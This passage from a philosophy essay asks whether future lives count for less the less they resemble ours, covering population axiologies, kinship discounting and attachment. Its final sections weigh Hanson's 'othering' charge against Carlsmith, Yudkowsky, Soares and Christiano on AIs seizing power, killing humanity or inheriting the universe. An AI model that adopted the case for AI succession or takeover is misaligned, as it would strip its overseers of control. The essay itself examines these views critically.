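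Average views combine badly with a discount for unlikeness. If ten billion merged beings with a welfare of 60 join ten billion familiar people with a welfare of 50, the average rises from 50 to 55. But if the newcomers' welfare is multiplied by 0.2, the average falls to 31. The discounted view therefore implies that their arrival makes the world much worse, although they are happier than everyone else and harm nobody.

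The average view has odd implications even without a discount. Parfit objected that, on this view, whether it would be bad to have a child now could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) imagined a king who tells the people of Fervia that their happiness is about to increase because a city of very happy Martians will become part of the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier.

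Critical-level views can account for resemblance more naturally. On these views, a life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds a certain level. That level could be higher for beings unlike us, while every extra unit of pain or pleasure in their lives still counts in full. If the level is 55 for the inhabitants of Changed people, each life adds 5, so their future is worth 40 billion × 5 = 200 billion, less than the 300 billion of Familiar people.

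However, an unlike being with a welfare of 30 now scores −25, so creating it would be bad even if it were glad to be alive. If familiar people adopted the ways of Changed people and their welfare rose from 50 to 60, each person's score would fall from 30 to 5. Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) apply a critical-level view to all sentient creatures in an essay on meat and animal research, and note that it gives the same ranking as ordinary utilitarianism when the population is constant. This is because a single critical level subtracts the same total from every option, so the ranking depends only on welfare. A level that rises as people's values drift loses this advantage, because the amount subtracted changes even when the population doesn't.

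On variable-value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in the 1980s, an extra happy person adds less value when many people already exist. The table uses one simple formula of this kind, which reduces the advantage of Changed people from nearly 5:1 to less than 2:1. The formula takes account of how many people there are, but not whether the extra people are alike.

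Some recent views do consider how similar lives are, but they reverse the discount by favoring variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* objects that many population theories imply that the best use of resources is a monoculture of identical copies of a few beings. MacAskill, who developed the alternative with Christian Tarsney, explains that on their view a life adds less value when many relevantly similar lives already exist. *Valuing Diversity* makes the related claim that, other things equal, a world with a greater variety of subjective experience is better.

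Suppose we apply the formula in the table separately to each way of life. Twenty billion familiar people with a welfare of 50 score 50 × 20/30, or about 33. If half of them are merged beings with the same welfare, each group scores 25 and the world scores 50. If past lives count too, a future of familiar people could lose value because so many people have already lived in much the same way. Someone who values variety has reason to keep some familiar people, as one kind among many, but no reason to want everyone to resemble us.

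### Whether anyone could complain

All these views compare outcomes as wholes, whereas person-affecting views start from the people a choice would make better or worse off. Narveson argued that every moral reason must concern somebody's benefit or injury. On his view, a couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy break no duty, because nobody exists whom they have failed to make happy, but if they have a child they know will be miserable, they have inflicted misery on someone.

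Broome (2005) quotes Narveson's summary, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it. Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends the position that we have strong moral reason not to create a life that won't be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it will be worth living.

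On such a view, neither the forty billion happy lives in Changed people nor the ten billion in Familiar people count in that future's favour. Resemblance doesn't count either, since being unlike us does not in itself harm anyone. Narveson thought that preferring a larger population to a smaller one was purely a matter of taste, apart from the effects on people who exist anyway. He could have said the same of preferring descendants who resemble us, for instance by falling in love.

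A defender of the intrinsic claim might reply that drift does injure someone, because it deprives people like Ilo of romance and privacy. Parfit, in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), gives a reason to doubt this. He claims that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. A social change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so its effects on who exists spread through the population. He thinks that after a century or two, nobody alive might have been born without the change. He asks how many of us could say we would have existed if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

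Large households would affect who is born at least as much as railways did. If Ilo's ancestors had gone on living in couples, she would not have existed to have a husband and a private study. Parfit thinks we may either claim or deny that causing people to exist can benefit them. Ilo's life is well worth living, so the change benefited her if existence can be a benefit, and neither benefited nor harmed her if it can't. She has no complaint in either case. The philosopher Michael Plant makes the general point in his 2023 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. He writes that we cannot make the far future better for anyone in particular, because a different policy means that Bob exists instead of Angela.

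Parfit holds that such choices still matter morally. In his best-known case, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given it a better start. Her child's life is worth living, so her decision was not worse for the child, but Parfit and most people who consider the case still think it would have been better if she had waited. To explain this, he suggests that if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people.

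This principle can support an objection to drift only on grounds of welfare. If the inhabitants of Changed people have a welfare of 40 and the same number of familiar people would have had 50, the drift was bad, though no one has grounds to complain of it. If the inhabitants have a welfare of 60 instead, the drift was good.

The non-identity problem also helps defenders of the discount. When drift takes centuries, different people exist at the end, so the drift doesn't benefit everyone, and the formula can rank the result as worse without violating the Pareto principle. But the formula still ranks a future as worse when just as many people live in it and all of them are better off than those who would otherwise have existed. Parfit's principle makes that ranking almost as hard to accept as a Pareto violation.

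Some people can complain about drift, because they would have existed without it. Suppose a couple raise their daughter in a way that leaves her unable to fall in love. She would have existed however they raised her, so she can complain if this upbringing made her life worse than it would otherwise have been. Her complaint would be just as strong if the upbringing had harmed her equally but made her more like us.

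## Reasons to care more about people who resemble us

A discount for unlikeness treats lives as less valuable the less they resemble ours, and most of its difficulties come from that. According to the partiality claim, resemblance affects only how much reason a particular person has to care about a life, not the life's value.

Suppose that when Nora decides what to do, she gives everyone's welfare a weight of 1 and adds as much as 4 more for people who are very like her. Someone just like her then counts five times as much as someone utterly unlike her. If a cruel government altered its victims until they no longer resembled her, she would have less extra reason to help them. But she would still think their world as bad as before, whereas under the discount the alteration counted as an improvement.

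Some survey answers suggest that people separate value from priority in this way. In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, discussed in Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), 64 percent of respondents said that a death from pollution in a hundred years would be as bad as one next year. Frederick also asked how many lives a programme would have to save a hundred years from now to match one that saves 100 lives today. The median answer was 324, equivalent to a discount of about 1.2 percent a year. Lloyd points out that someone can think two deaths equally bad and still have a stronger duty to prevent one of them. Frederick was cautious about such results, because respondents may take the choice itself as a hint that future lives should count for less, and may doubt that the promised benefits would ever arrive. His questions were also about distance in time, which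 is only loosely related to likeness.

None of this explains why resemblance should give anyone an extra reason to care. Nora has no special duty to people who share her shoe size, and parents put their children first whether or not the children take after them. So a defender of the partiality claim needs to identify a relationship that likeness creates, or at least tends to accompany. Writers on future generations have looked for one in community, kinship, and attachment to things that later people might carry on.

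### Community

The philosopher Martin Golding's "Obligations to Future Generations" (1972) makes our obligations to posterity depend on shared values. Golding defined posterity as generations with whom we "cannot expect in a literal sense to share a common life" (quoted in Partridge 1981, *What Do We Owe Posterity?*). Such people can't make agreements with us or return our favours. Golding thought we can still have obligations to them if they belong to our moral community, which they do if they share our social ideal, roughly our conception of the good life. The further ahead we look, the less we know about whether people will share that ideal. He even suggested that any obligation to remote generations might be an obligation not to plan for them.

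Whether Ilo and her housemates in Changed people share our social ideal depends on how we describe it. They share it if the ideal is a household full of affection in which everyone does a fair share of the work, but not if it includes a front door that locks.

One reply is that our descendants' ideals matter less than Golding supposed. Partridge points out that whatever music or sports they like, they will need cropland, clean water and protection from radiation. He also reports that defenders of duties to posterity say we face the same kind of ignorance about living people. We often don't know who a stranger is or what she wants, but it is still wrong to put her in danger.

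Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, raised a different objection, that Golding's account seems to lead to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism". He put the remark in a footnote and didn't develop it, but an example shows what the worry might be. Suppose the hill people and the coast people each bury a barrel of poison under a valley where clans will later live, and the clans will share the hill people's social ideal but not the coast people's. On Golding's account, the hill people may have an obligation to the clans that the coast people lack, even though the barrels are identical. On that account, a society of slaveholders would also owe more to descendants who kept slaves than to descendants who had freed theirs.

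Golding's defenders could answer that it is neither odd nor relativist for obligations to vary from person to person, since Nora has duties to her husband that her neighbours don't have. This answer works for extra concern, which is all the partiality claim requires, but it fails in the case of the barrels because the duty not to poison people doesn't depend on having something in common with them.

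Avner de-Shalit's *Why Posterity Matters* (1995) avoids this problem by dividing our duties into two kinds. De-Shalit thinks that a community can extend across generations, and his encyclopedia entry *Future generations, obligations to* (1998) calls this communitarian approach perhaps the most plausible one. As Lloyd explains the view, people nearer to us in time have a stronger claim on us to the extent that they are more likely to belong to our moral community, and de-Shalit uses "moral similarity" to explain what holds such a community together. Positive duties, such as saving money for later generations or leaving them good schools, weaken as those generations become more remote, but the duty not to cause them enormous harm remains. We therefore needn't fund larger dining halls for Ilo's people, but we mustn't leave them leaking radioactive waste, even if their households seem strange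 to us.

This position is more believable than Golding's, but it depends heavily on the distinction between harming people and failing to help them. Partridge counts the eradication of smallpox among the benefits that our civilisation has given to all later generations. Burying a flask of the virus that was bound to break open in a thousand years would do enormous harm. If doctors had stopped one village short of eradication to save a little money, the disease might have killed just as many people a thousand years later, but this would have been a failure to help. If the victims' way of life makes no difference to how harmful it is to bury the flask, it is hard to believe that it could make the doctors' decision nearly harmless.

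In Lloyd's summary, the economists Jerome Rothenberg and Thomas Schelling suggested that we typically discount the interests of future people because we feel less empathy for people whose culture, values and way of life we expect to differ from ours. This may well explain the discount, but it doesn't justify it. People have also felt less empathy for foreigners and for members of other religions.

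### Kinship and the discount rate

Kinship looks like a firmer basis for partiality, since almost everyone thinks that parents may put their own children first. Economists and philosophers have discussed it mainly in connection with the social discount rate, which is the minimum return that a project must earn to be worth what present people give up for it. The standard formula derives from work that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

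r = δ + ηg

Here *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the rate at which consumption grows, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses importance as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 1.5, then ηg is 3 percent. This part of the formula reflects only the fact that a meal or a coat is worth less to richer people. The term δ (delta), the rate of pure time preference, discounts welfare itself, so the same amount of happiness counts for less merely because it comes later. If δ is 1.5 percent in this example, *r* is 4.5 percent.

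Two economists who disagreed sharply about climate policy chose very different values for δ. William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent and Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent. With annual compounding, a unit of welfare *t* years from now has a weight of 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ, which gives these results:

| Years from now | Weight at 1.5 percent | Weight at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0.226 | 0.905 |
| **500** | 0.00058 | 0.607 |
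| **1,000** | 0.00000034 | 0.368 |
| **10,000** | Less than 1 in 10⁶⁴ | 0.000046 |

Stern's 0.1 percent rate allows for the yearly risk that humanity dies out for reasons unconnected with the policy under discussion. It doesn't express partiality, since he rejected any preference for earlier people. The 0.607 is the implied probability that humanity lasts another 500 years. If it does, the people alive then count in full.

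Most moral philosophers agree with Stern. Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time doesn't make her less deserving or her needs less pressing, so it can't reduce her moral status. Andreas Mogensen replies in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (2022) that caring less about people in the distant future need not imply that they have a lower status. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower status, or that everyone should put her first.

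Mogensen calls the view he defends discounting for kinship. Members of the next generation are our children, or our nieces and nephews if we have none, members of the one after are our grandchildren, and so on. Common sense allows or requires strong partiality towards our children and weaker partiality towards each later generation. On this view, time matters only as a convenient stand-in for distance in the family tree. Kinship need not be biological, so an adopted daughter can count as much as a biological one.

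In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit accepts that we may give special weight to our children's welfare and perhaps, to a lesser degree, to our grandchildren's, but he objects to turning this into a standard discount rate.

**Grave harms.** Parfit says that special relations make no moral difference when our acts may inflict severe harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. If you could save five people from a runaway trolley by turning it onto a track where it would kill one, your reasons against turning it seem much stronger if the one is your own child. He adds that the non-identity problem makes it unclear how often a large policy harms anyone in the distant future.

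The trolley case shows that kinship can strengthen the duty not to kill, but not that the duty is weak towards everyone else. A man has a compelling reason not to poison a stranger's well, even if he has a stronger reason not to poison his son's. Parfit is therefore partly right, even if he overstates his point, and de-Shalit's lasting duty not to cause enormous harm can withstand Mogensen's reply.

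Parfit also objects that a discount for kinship should level off, which a constant discount rate never does. Effects on our children may concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but he doubts that effects on the fifth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixth.

Mogensen accepts that we owe everybody some concern and that only our extra concern for our descendants fades with each generation, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At a constant discount rate of 1.5 percent, welfare in 500 years has a weight of 1/1,710. To justify that weight, we would have to care more about a benefit to one of us than about equal benefits to 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500, but at 1.5 percent it does so after about 417 years.

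### A discount that never reaches zero

Lloyd reaches a curve of the same general shape with a different argument. He imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker that contains two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people five days from now, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 seventy years from now. She can stop only one. Many people he has asked think she should stop the earlier missile. He defends what he calls Robust Temporalism, the view that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save.

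Lloyd's argument relies on what each person can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people of the first town in five days' time can affect nearly all the same later events, so they share a moral burden. By the time the second missile is due, seventy years of those events will be in the past, and nobody will be able to affect them. Lloyd suggests that sharing this burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does. The relationship seems thin, since Nora also shares it with burglars and with people she has never heard of. Lloyd claims only that his argument shifts the burden of proof onto his critics.

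His case is useful here because it holds resemblance fixed. To make both towns equally easy to imagine, he stipulates that little social or technological change occurs in seventy years, so their residents are extremely similar. Anyone who still favours the first town is responding to time rather than resemblance. By the same reasoning, the inhabitants of Familiar people and Unfamiliar minds would have equal claims on us if they lived at the same date and were all moral agents.

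Lloyd thinks that however much we discount the duty to save people, its strength must level off above zero, because we have a general duty to save people regardless of special relationships. Otherwise, one early death would eventually outweigh a billion later ones, a result that Parfit pointed out and Lloyd finds extremely implausible.

A discount that levels off can reverse a government's priorities merely because time has passed. Suppose the general duty has a weight of 0.2, and nearness adds 0.8, which halves with every fifty years of distance. A government can save either 100 people in 200 years' time or 150 people in 250 years' time. Today the 100 count for 100 × 0.25 = 25 and the 150 count for 150 × 0.225 = 33.75, so it should plan to save the later group. After 200 years, the 100 count in full and the 150 count for 150 × 0.6 = 90, so its successors should save the earlier group, even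 if nothing else has changed.

Economists usually regard a reversal like this as irrational. Mogensen replies that a charge of inconsistency applies only to attitudes within a single outlook. Two people who disagree are not inconsistent just because their views conflict. A society in 200 years will consist of different people with different relatives, so they have no reason to rank the two groups as we do. This is persuasive for kinship, but less so for someone deciding today whether to bind her successors to a plan, since she knows that they will want to undo it and will have good reasons to.

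### What kinship does and doesn't justify

Levelling off also limits how much a discount can excuse. If the weight never falls below 1/500, four trillion future people count for as much as the eight billion or so alive now. Mogensen accepts that concern for a very large future population could therefore dominate our decisions, and that present people might have to make great sacrifices for it. (He adds, citing a survey of the subject by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, that there are other ways to avoid extreme demands, such as assuming that extra consumption loses importance faster.)

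Mogensen also distinguishes the partiality that morality permits from the partiality it requires. Most people think a mother may buy her child an expensive present, even though a cheap one would please the child and the money saved could help children in extreme poverty. She then gives her own child hundreds or thousands of times the weight she gives a stranger's child, but nobody thinks she has to. Mogensen concludes that some discount for distant kin may be obligatory, but most of it is optional.

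Kinship also gives people a reason to favor only their own relatives. A Danish woman with no relatives in Bangladesh is as unrelated to Bangladeshis living today as to those who will live in 2200. If she is choosing between clean water for Bangladeshis today and flood protection for those in 2200, kinship gives her no reason to discount the later group's interests. Someone in Dhaka might have such a reason, so there is no single discount rate that everyone should use.

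Mogensen tries to restore a single rate by asking what humanity as a whole has reason to do. In his example, Hiroko's son Kasei and Nadezhda's daughter Nikki are drowning, and so is Zoya, a stranger to them all. By working together, the two mothers can save exactly two of the three. Hiroko is partial only to Kasei, and Nadezhda only to Nikki, but together they have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. Similarly, the present generation may together have most reason to favour the next generation, since every future person will be descended from somebody alive now.

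He leaves open how individual reasons combine into a shared one. For example, Kasei's parents have a special reason to save him, but no larger group that includes them is his parent. And the shared point of view doesn't allow a steeper discount. It is an accident that we haven't discovered living humans on other planets who were outside our community, and our distant descendants should not count for less than such people would have.

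### When kin and like-minded people differ

These imaginary humans also show that kinship and shared values can give us reasons to help different people. Suppose the people on the other planet fall in love, keep diaries and would be furious if anyone read their letters, but Ilo is Nora's direct descendant. Kinship gives Nora more reason to help Ilo, while a moral community like Golding's gives her more reason to help the strangers. Hanson, who thinks descent matters more than likeness, would favor helping Ilo.

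Kinship and likeness can also change in opposite directions over time. Suppose the distance between Nora's values and those of her descendants rises to 0.3 by the fourth generation, then drops to 0.05 by the eighth after a revival of old customs. If concern for kin halves with each generation, it falls from 1/16 for the fourth to 1/256 for the eighth, while concern based on likeness would rise. A discount based on kinship therefore can't replace one based on unlikeness unless values drift steadily in one direction, and even then the two kinds of concern might fall at very different rates.

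Kinship may even give Nora a reason to help people whose values she dislikes. Hubin notes that anyone who represents her children's interests must also represent her grandchildren's, because her children will care about them, and the same reasoning extends to later generations. Howarth (1992), in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, applies similar reasoning to duties. If Nora owes her daughter a decent start in life, she arguably also owes her the means to give her own children one, and each generation passes the duty on. The duty continues indefinitely, even if nobody loves their remote descendants. It would extend to Ilo whatever she thought of marriage, because it depends on what parents owe their children, not on whether the children agree with them.

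If kinship doesn't favour resemblance, shared values might still create a bond. The philosopher Niko Kolodny notes that we expect solidarity among people who have been through the same hardship, such as soldiers who fought in the same war, even if they never met. Mogensen considers whether living through the same historical moment, such as the Great Recession or the Syrian civil war, could create a similar bond. He thinks this bond would be very weak, and he expects the same of every tie except kinship.

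He may be too pessimistic about shared values. People have gone to prison for fellow believers in countries they had never visited, and few would do that for someone just because they both remembered the same recession. But believers usually also share institutions, leaders and enemies. It is much less clear that Nora owes anything extra to a person on another planet who happens to like a quiet study too. Likeness without connection seems to justify a preference about as strong as the one she might feel for a stranger reading her favourite novel on a train.

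### Attachment to what already exists

*Future Generations* (1993), by the philosopher John O'Neill, argues that later people can benefit us. This counters an old college Fellow whom the essayist Joseph Addison described in 1714, who complained that we are always doing something for posterity and said he would like to see posterity do something for us. O'Neill uses examples from science, where the success of one generation's work can depend on later generations. A mathematician who dies with half a proof has achieved more if somebody eventually finishes it.

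The philosopher Douglas MacLean makes a related argument in the same publication as *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*. He says that many of our most important interests concern the world rather than our own satisfaction. We value research, political causes and monuments partly because they contribute to a world that will outlast us. Protecting these things means passing them on to people who can appreciate them. If we stopped caring about posterity, we would undermine the value these things have in our own lives.

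In *Rescuing Conservatism*, G. A. Cohen argues more generally that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when destroying them would let us replace them with something somewhat better. Suppose a museum owns a painting worth 100 units, and a living artist could scrape the canvas clean and paint one worth 105. Someone who cares only about total value should let her. Cohen thinks this treats the old painting as a mere container for value, when we value the painting itself. He accepts that a large enough gain could outweigh this reason, and he doesn't think it applies to preserving injustice.

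On this view, Nora has a reason to resist a change that would destroy marriage to make room for households of forty, even if the households would be slightly better. She has no such reason if the households would exist alongside marriage. But the argument supports preserving whatever valuable things exist at the time, whether or not they belong to people who resemble her. Ilo's people could use the same argument to keep their households if a reformer offered them a return to private couples.

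Cohen also distinguishes valuing a particular thing for what it is from valuing it because of its connection with oneself. His example of the second is an old eraser that he would have hated to lose, though he knew it was nothing special. Only the second fits the partiality claim neatly. If marriage is a valuable institution, everyone has some reason to preserve it, including people who have never married, but if Nora wants it to last because it has been her life, only she has that reason.

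Samuel Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) applies ideas of this kind to humanity as a whole. Scheffler asks us to imagine that everyone alive will live out a normal lifespan but no more children will be born. He thinks many people would then lose interest in much of what they do. Cancer research that would take a century would be pointless, and much scholarship, art and political reform might be too. On this view, our own lives can go well only if we expect other people to live after us, which is an answer to Addison's Fellow.

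Scheffler gives several reasons for wanting humanity to survive and flourish. We have an interest in its survival, we love it, and we want the things we value to last. We also have a kind of reciprocity with future people, because they give our activities a point and we give them a world to live in. None of these reasons depends on adding up the welfare of everyone who might ever live.

However, an account that leaves out welfare misses some reasons to care about the future. Suppose two policies would both keep our universities, languages and customs alive for ten thousand years, but the second would also leave a billion people in a remote colony in constant pain. The second is plainly much worse, even though nobody's attachments need favour either policy. Attachment also gives no reason to avoid harming future people to a man who cares about no tradition and doesn't mind whether humanity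 survives. Scheffler's reasons are much more convincing as an addition to ordinary concern for people's welfare than as a replacement for it.

### How much change an attachment can survive

Whether attachment supports the partiality claim depends on what we are attached to. A mathematician's work could survive in Unfamiliar minds, since merged beings might use her theorem and extend it. Readers in Changed people would understand a poet's work about jealousy but pity him for having written it, and merged beings might not understand it at all. Both the mathematician and the poet need successors who care about the subject of their work, but neither needs successors who resemble them in other ways. The same future might therefore be very close to us for one person's purposes and very distant for another's.

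Someone could instead be attached to the human species. Johnson argues that although future generations don't yet exist, *Homo sapiens* does, and that it has moral significance as a whole. An attachment to the species would survive any change in values that left its members human, so it would survive Changed people completely. But it would survive just as well if every human were like Kit, content with his soup and his box to tick. Most people who say they love humanity would not be satisfied with that, so they must also be attached to some of the things humans do.

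An attachment to a tradition raises a harder problem, because traditions can change without ending. An English speaker from the year 1000 could not follow a conversation in London today, but parents and children understood each other throughout. If we care only that each generation learns from the last, no amount of gradual change can destroy what we are attached to. Twenty steps of 0.05 in the same direction could take a society to the greatest possible value distance, and it would still be our society by this test. If we care instead about a list of features, such as marriage, privacy and jokes, the attachment ends when enough of them have gone, and two people with different lists will disagree about when that is.

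Attachments to individual people suggest that continuity often matters more than particular traits. A father whose daughter emigrates, changes her religion and forgets his language usually goes on loving her, and few of us would admire him if he loved her less because of those changes. But he knew her before she changed, whereas Nora has never met anyone who will be alive in ten thousand years, so she has no earlier affection to carry over. She can still hope that somebody will continue her work. A merged mind that found her history of the town in its library and corrected the dates would be doing so, even if it couldn't imagine why anyone would want a quiet room to write in.

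## Human descendants and artificial successors

Many people who could accept strange human descendants are horrified by the idea of artificial ones. Hanson thinks this is inconsistent. He argues that human values will in time drift as far from ours as AI values, that AIs will also be our descendants, and that fearing them much more than future humans is prejudice. If he is right, someone who accepts Changed people can't object to artificial successors just because their values differ from ours.

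### Hanson's argument

Hanson made his case in 2023, partly in two essays for the online magazine Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* and *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human cultures are very malleable, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy.
2. Within a century or so, technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster than they do now.
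3. So even without AI, our human descendants will soon have values very different from ours.
4. Companies will design AIs to fill roles that humans fill now, so AIs will think and act roughly as humans do.
5. So AIs will not differ from us much more than future humans will.
6. AIs will inherit our culture, which makes them our descendants.
7. So people who fear AIs far more than future humans are treating one kind of descendant as an enemy for no good reason.

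Hanson calls this last attitude "othering". If change happened at fifty times its present pace, a thousand years' worth would take only twenty years, so Nora could live to see something like Changed people. Hanson thinks living people might then come into conflict with more powerful human descendants.

The claim that AIs are our descendants relies on a broad use of the word "gene". Hanson uses it for whatever in us codes for our behaviour and that of our descendants, and says most of this has been culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs a tendency to value love, laughter, art, law and liberty, and he expects AIs to pass these values on to the AIs they help to build. He compares people who would stop AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because settlers in space would one day outnumber those who stayed behind. Hanson thinks it makes no evolutionary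 sense to be hostile to one kind of descendant before it exists.

The comparison assumes that AIs would be our descendants, as everyone agrees settlers would be, but that is what Hanson needs to show. His appeal to natural selection doesn't help much, since we need not want what selection favours. Cultural inheritance also comes in degrees. A machine trained on human writing might keep our grammar and our chess openings but not our kindness, so even if it is a descendant in Hanson's sense, it may not have inherited anything that makes a future good.

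### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replied to Hanson in a 2024 essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* As he reconstructs the dispute, people worried about AI think AIs are more likely than future humans to murder people and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that fearing AIs more than future humans is arbitrary favouritism. Carlsmith agrees that this follows if Hanson's denials are true, but he doubts them.

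Even if human descendants and AIs are equally likely to ruin the future, we shouldn't necessarily relax. Suppose Nora thinks human descendants have a 10 percent chance of producing a worthless future and AIs an 80 percent chance. Hanson then convinces her that the chances are equal. It would be equally consistent for her to put both at 10 percent, or to put both at 80 percent and start worrying about human drift as well.

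Carlsmith explores the idea that if human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants' world was worthless to us, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to try to influence human values as well as those of AIs. He says this need not mean fixing today's values, since we could leave room for changes we would approve of on reflection. It also wouldn't mean brainwashing anyone. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties, and you have not altered Sally's mind because she never existed.

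Hanson can reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. But almost anyone, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that the process that created them did not create someone with other values instead. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not force their values on us. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

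Hanson cannot accept this reassuring story, because he denies that reasoning explains much of the change. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, their example suggests that we will be horrified by our descendants, and gives us no reason to welcome that. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. He is also somewhat uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and thinks that discussions of AI should take this discomfort seriously.

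### Welcoming strange minds

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the charge of prejudice. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they care about minds whose bodies, thoughts and values are nothing like ours. They hope humanity will build such minds one day, and they would regard a future fixed to 21st-century values as dystopian. But they oppose building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to make it pursue the kind of future they hope for.

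Soares had explained the difference in 2023 with an example about ice cream. He prefers vanilla to chocolate, and it wouldn't matter if AIs didn't. But he also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and wants alien minds to feel satisfaction when they fulfil their alien desires. This wish is broader than a taste for vanilla, but Soares agrees with Yudkowsky that it is also a human value that other minds may lack. In a parable, he imagines humans meeting the drones of a conscious ant queen. The drones want to kill the humans for their resources and offer to trade only because the humans are too strong. When the humans ask whether sentient beings don't naturally respect one another, the drones reply that this is a peculiarity of humans.

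Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who want a diverse universe can't safely give complete control of it to a mind that doesn't want one, though they might welcome that mind as one neighbour among many. Complicated goals are not enough to make a future valuable. In another of Soares's parables, an AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that are all different but that nobody watches or enjoys. This is the same case as "Goals without experience", except that the goals are more elaborate.

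This answers Hanson's charge of prejudice, but it does not show that he is wrong about what AIs will be like, which is partly a factual question.

### Culture, violence and consciousness

Hanson expects AIs to absorb human values because companies will design and test them for human roles. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into the economy will have values like ours. A shop assistant, for example, can learn to smile at customers without learning to like them. In *Losing the Future*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no reason why gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI during training, should tend to produce a caring mind. Their opponents can reply that there is no reason to expect random or monstrous aims either. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people assign low value to futures shaped by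 unaligned AIs in large part because they picture a stereotype, the paperclipper, which cares only about making paperclips.

The dispute about violence concerns what keeps people peaceful now. Hanson thinks it is mainly the threat of punishment and social disapproval, not altruism. Working adults could kill the retired and take their property, but anyone who starts such a revolution has to fear being the target of the next one. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* makes a similar comparison with genetically engineered humans, who might become smarter than everyone else and still work within existing institutions. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that AIs may not unite against us, just as smart people have never formed an army against everyone else.

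However, workers expect to grow old, and most of them love somebody who is retired, whereas AIs would not expect to become human. Carlsmith also objects that laws protecting humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the physical power. Hanson accepts that a violent revolution is possible, and thinks enslaving AIs would make such a revolution more dangerous.

The violence of a transition from humans to AIs doesn't determine how good the future after it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares say that killing everyone would be a tragedy in its own right, whatever came next. *The standard case for delaying AI* points out that AIs who drove humans to extinction might still build a civilisation across many galaxies, so not all future value need be lost. Both claims could be true, because a good future would not excuse the killing.

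The value of the outcome depends most on whether the successors are conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the most efficient ways of thinking don't require consciousness. The chess computer Deep Blue calculated its chances of winning, and it would not have played better if its designers had made it feel pleasure and pain instead. An AI that began with feelings might remove them if they didn't serve its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness well below 50 percent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower. They don't claim to understand the subject well enough to be confident.

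Hanson writes that the question of when AIs might become conscious agents won't much affect his analysis. This may be true of wages and property, but it isn't true of the value of a future. The values of human descendants and machines could be equally far from ours, while only the humans felt anything. The consistency argument therefore depends on the premise that AIs will be conscious, or that it doesn't matter whether they are.

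The machines' future can have positive expected value even if we are unsure whether they would be conscious. If there is a 40 percent chance that the machines would feel anything, and a 30 percent chance that machines with feelings would create good lives on a large scale, the chance of a good future is 12 percent. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on this calculation but use very different probabilities.

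### Which AIs would make good successors

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which AIs we should be content to leave the universe to. By his definition, an aligned AI tries to do what the people it works for want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9.

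Christiano thinks sympathy for AIs can mislead us. We should treat a conscious AI kindly, but that doesn't mean we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. Christiano says it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit as it is to imagine AIs as our children, making their own strange art among the stars. Companies may also design AIs to seem sympathetic, and then anyone who doubted that such an AI deserved the universe would look like a monster.

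He also rejects the view that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. His main reason is the golden rule. He would hesitate to wrong the inhabitants of another planet for the same reasons that he would hesitate to wrong another country, and an unaligned AI might be in a similar position. He illustrates this with a plan that he calls insane and hopelessly impractical:

1. Simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours.
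2. Test whether its members are kind enough to give a simulated civilisation of their own the same chance.
3. If they are, show them the real world and let them take control.

If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world but gain another, which Christiano thinks would be much better than everyone accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction. The test is meant to stop selfish civilisations from keeping their own world and taking somebody else's. Some commenters doubted that we could predict aliens' behaviour well enough to run the test.

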